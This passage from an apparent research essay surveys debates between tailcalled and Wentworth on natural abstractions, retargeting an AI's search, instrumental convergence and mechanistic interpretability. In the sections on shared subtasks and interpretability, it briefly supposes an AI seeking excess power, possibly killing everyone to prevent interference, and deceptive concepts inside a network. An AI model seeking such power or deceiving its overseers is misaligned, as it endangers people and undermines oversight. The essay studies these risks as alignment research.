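tailcalled answered that question with the causal backbone conjecture, published later on the same day as the essay about cubes. The causal backbone consists of the flows of limited resources, and the entities able to redirect them, that shape most large outcomes. The resources include mass, energy, space and time, and perhaps money.

The argument starts from the fact that everything that happens uses some of these resources. When causes push in opposite directions, the one with more resources usually determines the outcome. Interactions between resources have produced enormous complexity, nearly all of which has almost no influence on where the resources go next. But a few entities have exceptional influence, and tailcalled's examples include the sun, the chip company NVIDIA and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Occasionally the distribution of resources shifts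 massively, and those who relied on the old distribution and aren't ready for the new one decline or die out.

An agent therefore has to model the parts of the backbone that affect it directly. Because other agents do the same, the parts become closely connected, and tailcalled expects this to give every agent a reason to model the most influential entities in full.

Like the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture predicts that different minds will share concepts, but far fewer of them. Two agents might both understand the food supply but share no concept of lichen, even if lichen has a natural latent. In 2022, tailcalled had proposed a similar idea, that very different goals have many subtasks in common.

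The conjecture is unproven. tailcalled framed it as a potential selection theorem, a result about what kind of agent survives selection, but did not define influence mathematically or state conditions under which an agent that doesn't model the backbone must fail.

Being ready for a shift doesn't always require a model of it, either. Rats have thrived as cities grew, without understanding trade, because they eat almost anything and breed quickly. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (2025) that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. Such systems are a problem for the conjecture as well as for Conant and Ashby's theorem.

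Readers' main objection was about energy. One commenter on the essay about cubes argued that people don't care about most energy. The oceans contain a vast amount, but nearly all of it is useless because it is in a high-entropy state, spread too evenly for anything to draw on. People want free energy, the part that can do work, which exists only in low-entropy states. The commenter thought that agents quickly learn to notice these states because doing so is an easy way to reduce their uncertainty about the world, which would mean that information does lead them to what matters.

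tailcalled agreed that free energy is especially important, but doubted that people focus on it as strongly as the commenter believed. Between the power outlet and the snack cabinet, tailcalled wrote, people are "pretty unconstrained by it". This concedes a good deal, since a resource that hardly constrains anyone can't explain much of what they need to model. The conjecture copes better than the earlier essay did, because it includes other scarce resources and the entities that redirect them. But an agent still has to use information to find out which resources are scarce and who controls them.

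tailcalled has not developed the conjecture into a theorem. The statistical essay belongs to a series, *Linear Diffusion of Sparse Lognormals*, which tailcalled put temporarily on halt after running out of essays written in advance. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, so that a few of its values are very large. In a later comment, tailcalled named the origin of these large causes as one of the big questions that the series had not addressed. The best answer so far, tailcalled thought, was that they all begin with energy from the sun, which then splits up and recombines in complicated ways.

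### Which latents to track

Wentworth does not seem to have answered the conjecture directly. The closest thing to a reply came two months later, in the comments on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), a post by Wentworth and Lorell. A commenter whose argument closely matches tailcalled's wrote that real agents end up with a "fractal of latents", and that for purposes like alignment one wants to ignore the vast majority of them. The commenter objected that natural latents don't seem to pick out what really matters.

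One of the post's two authors answered that latents differ in how much of the world they cover. The features cats share cover all the world's cats, whereas one cat's genome covers only that cat's cells. An agent should therefore expect the shared features to be more relevant, unless it has particular reasons to think otherwise, such as living near that cat.

The commenter was not convinced. Cats hardly matter to most things, but a mouse has to avoid the cat at every encounter, starting with the first. The features that all cats share may also not be the most important, since cats might matter most for their combined effect on other species.

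The reply gives agents a way to choose between latents, but it relies on an added assumption about size, not on mediation or redundancy. In that respect it moves towards tailcalled's view, though it uses volume of space and time where tailcalled uses resources. Volume is a crude measure of importance. The faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe fills all of space at nearly the same temperature, yet few people ever need to think about it.

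Information overload is less of a problem if agents can recognise a latent without knowing its value, as in Wentworth's example of the tree genome. Wentworth and Lorell describe wanting a mental pointer to the information relevant to dogs in general, without necessarily tracking all of it. An agent could hold many such pointers using few resources and fill in the details when needed, but it would still have to decide which pointers to follow up.

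The commenter then argued that Wentworth and Lorell's model explains well why such different agents have interpretable features in common, but is not good at guiding people who want to build better interpretability methods or find out what those methods might miss. The author preferred to avoid questions about what should be, and suggested asking instead when and why one agent uses a latent that another does not. The commenter objected that value is long-tailed, so a theory that has to fit everything will mostly fit things of little worth, and proposed concentrating on the best of what exists.

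## What could abstraction research do for alignment?

Wentworth wants a theory of abstraction largely to help with interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. His plan is to find the concepts a network has learned, choose one that stands for something people want, and make the network pursue it. tailcalled agrees with some of the reasoning behind this plan but came to doubt that anyone will find the important concepts by looking inside networks.

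### Retargeting the search

Wentworth set out the plan in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has a concept of a suitable target. This might be human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and shutdown. The plan also assumes that the AI has developed a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve whatever goal it receives. With good enough interpretability tools, developers would then:

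1. Identify the AI's internal concept of the target.
2. Identify the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it pursues that concept.

Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing out the target in the AI's internal language than picking a concept from a list. Developers would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, so that a half-formed search doesn't become aimed at another target.

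The plan would remove the problem of inner alignment, which is ensuring that a system pursues the goal its developers intend it to learn. It would not solve outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

One commenter doubted the assumption about search. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of its work is choosing which few plans to consider. If its shortcuts for choosing them are specific to the old goal, the system will be bad at pursuing a new one. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose tables of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible.

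Wentworth replied to the first commenter that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, you can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line. He suggested that natural abstractions and instrumentally convergent subgoals (steps that very different goals have in common) are shortcuts of this kind. The commenter came to accept that a system could work this way, but still expected real ones to be more closely tuned to their training.

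### Where the plan needs the hypothesis

The first step fails if the network has no concept close to the target. Good behaviour doesn't guarantee a recognisable concept. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pointed out that a system could act optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs. He therefore expects convergence to come from training that favours robust solutions, such as strategies that still work when the data change a little.

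Developers also have to translate between the network's concepts and their own. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which two agents can translate each other's latents, but it doesn't show where to find those latents in a network. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in a trained system tend to match natural abstractions in its environment. No one has proved such a theorem. In *The Plan* (2025), he calls the half of the programme about minds wide open, and says that natural latents specify what information a system needs to pass around but give much less detail about how to represent it.

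Without that theory, researchers have to guess which parts of a network to treat as units, and the units they choose often turn out to be polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated things. Some people conclude that the world is too complicated for clean units to exist. Wentworth answers that researchers chose neurons, or directions in the network's activity, because these are easy to measure, and that polysemanticity shows they chose badly. He once thought evolved organisms would be hopeless to understand too, but changed his mind after reading Uri Alon's textbook on the circuits inside cells. The analogy is encouraging, but his answer is hard to refute, because one can always blame a failure on the wrong units.

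Wentworth also argues that an approximate match between concepts is enough, as long as it holds everywhere. Suppose that U is what people really want, P is the proxy the AI pursues, and the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the best option according to P and y is the best according to U, then:

U(x) ≥ P(x) − ε ≥ P(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

The loss from pursuing the proxy is therefore at most 2ε. The loss can be large only if the proxy is badly wrong in some cases, as in the story of the Soviet nail factory that was judged by the number of nails it made and so produced useless tacks.

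This requirement is stricter than the conditions on a natural latent, which measure error as an average and so can hide rare failures. A powerful optimiser may steer towards those failures. tailcalled's complaint that information measures give too little weight to rare, large things is most serious here, although tailcalled did not apply it to this argument.

Even if the hypothesis is true, ordinary training may not make an AI pursue the right concept. Wentworth gave roughly a 10% chance that rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear would be enough. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so the concept of what raters will approve of fits the rewards better than the concept of what is good. Wentworth therefore wants to set the AI's target directly.

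### Shared subtasks and power

Three months after Wentworth published the retargeting plan, tailcalled's *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (2022) gave a reason to expect general abilities to exist at all. The argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible task. For example, correct arithmetic earns a good score on a normal test but a terrible one on a test that deducts a point for each right answer. The average counts both tests equally, but the first kind is far more common in real life.

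According to tailcalled, general intelligence is possible because real problems share subtasks, so a solution to one is useful for many others. tailcalled counts gaining resources among these subtasks, along with algorithms such as the convolutions that networks use to process images. An AI that can classify only one image is of little use, and an AI that can earn money is more useful than one that can't. People therefore want AI to pursue instrumentally convergent goals, and the difficulty is directing the resulting power without unwanted side effects.

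Erik Jenner largely agreed, but argued in the comments that developers could still try to limit power-seeking. An AI building nanotechnology, for example, would need experiments and computing power. It might also kill everyone to prevent interference, which would make success more likely but isn't necessary from our point of view. Jenner favoured working both on aligning powerful systems and on doing the same tasks with systems that seek less power.

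tailcalled replied that "limiting power-seeking" is a poor guide to a solution, because it describes only what to avoid, and often what it describes is something people want. Researchers should work out which kinds of power-seeking to limit. A corrigible AI might even accumulate a great deal of infrastructure, as long as it chose not to use it against the people it answers to.

Jenner's argument still stands, since some power is unnecessary for a task whatever the AI intends to do with it. tailcalled's example shows that the amount of power isn't all that matters. But to build the AI in that example, developers would have to make it understand and care about what counts as using power against someone, so they would still face the problem of concepts.

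Logan Zoellner objected that intelligence depends on simplicity rather than instrumental convergence. An agent that favours simple explanations does well because our universe is orderly. Zoellner imagined an algorithm that has to play Go and factor large integers on an abstract computer. It has no real-world resources to acquire, yet a preference for simplicity would still help it.

tailcalled answered that Go players do rely on shared subtasks. All games use the same 19-by-19 grid, for instance, and patterns such as "ladders" recur in many positions. Factoring has almost nothing in common with this, and people do in fact use different algorithms for it. The main exception is that both tasks benefit from computing power.

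Much of this disagreement depends on how broadly one defines a subtask. If methods of reasoning count, finding simple explanations is a subtask that many problems share, and Zoellner's example fits tailcalled's account. But the account then comes close to being true by definition, because any method that works on many problems counts as convergent.

### Are human values a natural target?

tailcalled and Wentworth both trace general abilities to regularities in the environment, and both treat the direction of those abilities as a separate problem. Wentworth's straight-line estimate is a good example of a solution to a shared subtask. tailcalled once put forward a thesis close to the retargeting plan, that a general way to interpret a system's search for good actions would be enough to solve alignment, and suggested developing it on chess.

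However, shared subtasks explain only why agents with different goals want the same means. They give an AI a reason to learn about money and computing power, but not to want what people want. An AI that deals with people would have to learn something about their values to predict their behavior, but it could use that knowledge for any purpose.

The LessWrong user jacob_cannell proposed using convergence to get around this. If people also need power to achieve their goals, an AI that increases their power will help them in the long run without having to know what those goals are. jacob_cannell acknowledged that the AI might still need a model of short-term values such as pleasure, and that choosing whom to empower is not simple.

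Wentworth guessed in 2022 that an AI would be more likely to have a usable concept of "user intention" than of "human values". A commenter on *The Plan* was more doubtful, arguing that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built and may not be natural for an AI. How people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on how their minds are built, so copying their current concepts wouldn't be enough. This objection extends the point Wentworth conceded to Soto from differences in what observers can sense to differences in how they think.

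Another commenter questioned whether a small edit can give a mind a new long-term goal. Their example was a person who will spend 50 years alone on a well-supplied island, and whose brain you want to edit so that they spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. Making them work on it for ten minutes seems feasible in principle. But over the years they will ask themselves why they are doing this, and the edit can't simply remove their ability to ask such questions, because they need it to do good mathematics.

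A third commenter replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than the ones they make for their own goals. This suggests that planning ability is separable from goals, at least over short periods. It is weaker evidence about whether the two stay separable over decades, and the first two steps of Wentworth's plan would not show whether the new goal will last.

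### Are the concepts in the network?

tailcalled has made few direct statements about what Wentworth's programme can deliver. The clearest dates from August 2024, when someone defended interpretability research as a building block for retargeting the search. tailcalled replied that retargeting is interesting only if the search can do "big stuff in the world", and that language models could not. Language models now carry out long tasks as agents, so this reason no longer holds. In another comment, tailcalled wrote that the main hope for dealing with deception would be for the concepts people care about to have a larger magnitude in the network than the deceptive ones.

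In September 2024 tailcalled made a broader criticism in *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. tailcalled compares this to trying to explain kings by studying their molecules instead of the conflict between farmers and bandits. Training leaves imprints of such large phenomena on a network, but each imprint need not be in one place. tailcalled would rather study how things outside the network shaped it, for example by dividing its weights into the parts due to plants, animals and fungi. In the comments, tailcalled traced this view to the work on software performance that led to linear diffusion of sparse lognormals.

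The essay does not discuss the natural abstraction hypothesis, and it conflicts more with Wentworth's plan than with the hypothesis. A concept spread thinly over a network resembles a general factor with many weak indicators. Each part of the network reveals little about the concept, but any large part might be enough to recover it, as redundancy requires. For Wentworth's plan, developers would still have to locate the concept well enough to connect the search to it.

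One critic argued that the right units need not correspond to neurons or layers, which is also Wentworth's position. Another argued that a network is likely to concentrate a concept in one feature, because it benefits from recognising when bandits threaten farmers, and using one such feature for all further inferences is more efficient than keeping several incomplete copies. tailcalled answered by distinguishing the conflict that produces kings, a king's whole effect on the kingdom, the physical king, and the word "king". tailcalled thought that language models certainly represent the word but have seen only scattered fragments of the effect on the kingdom.

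A third critic pointed to the abstract features that Anthropic had found in one of its Claude models with sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. tailcalled said that these were features of text rather than of reality. The distinction is real, but tailcalled gave no test for it. Sparse autoencoders later lost some support for other reasons. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

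tailcalled's experiments on Llama-8b, a small model from 2024, also looked for concentrated structure. After ranking the directions in which the model's layers wrote, tailcalled counted how many it needed to reproduce each of four outputs:

| Output | Directions needed, out of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| The meaning of life | 1,886 |
| English to French translation | 2,518 |
| Congratulations to a team | 2,696 |
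| The theory of relativity | 3,329 |

tailcalled had hoped to find some directions that every task used and others specific to one task. Instead, the overlap between any two sets was within about 1% of what random choice would give.

tailcalled did not present this as a test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, and it would be a poor one. The number of directions a network needs is not the number of concepts it has. One sample contained only 2,272 writes, which cannot span more than 2,272 directions, so the counts may partly reflect the length of the text. The coding error matters even more, because it left out the feed-forward layers, which contain the model's neurons.

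In the comments on *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, one critic offered more direct evidence that a concept can have a definite place in a network. Removing a gender feature found by a sparse autoencoder changed the probabilities that Pythia-70M, a very small language model, gave to pronouns. However, the critic did not expect the model to have a gender feature that also covered biology, such as the difference in size between eggs and sperm. Retargeting would require a much broader concept, such as what a user intends.
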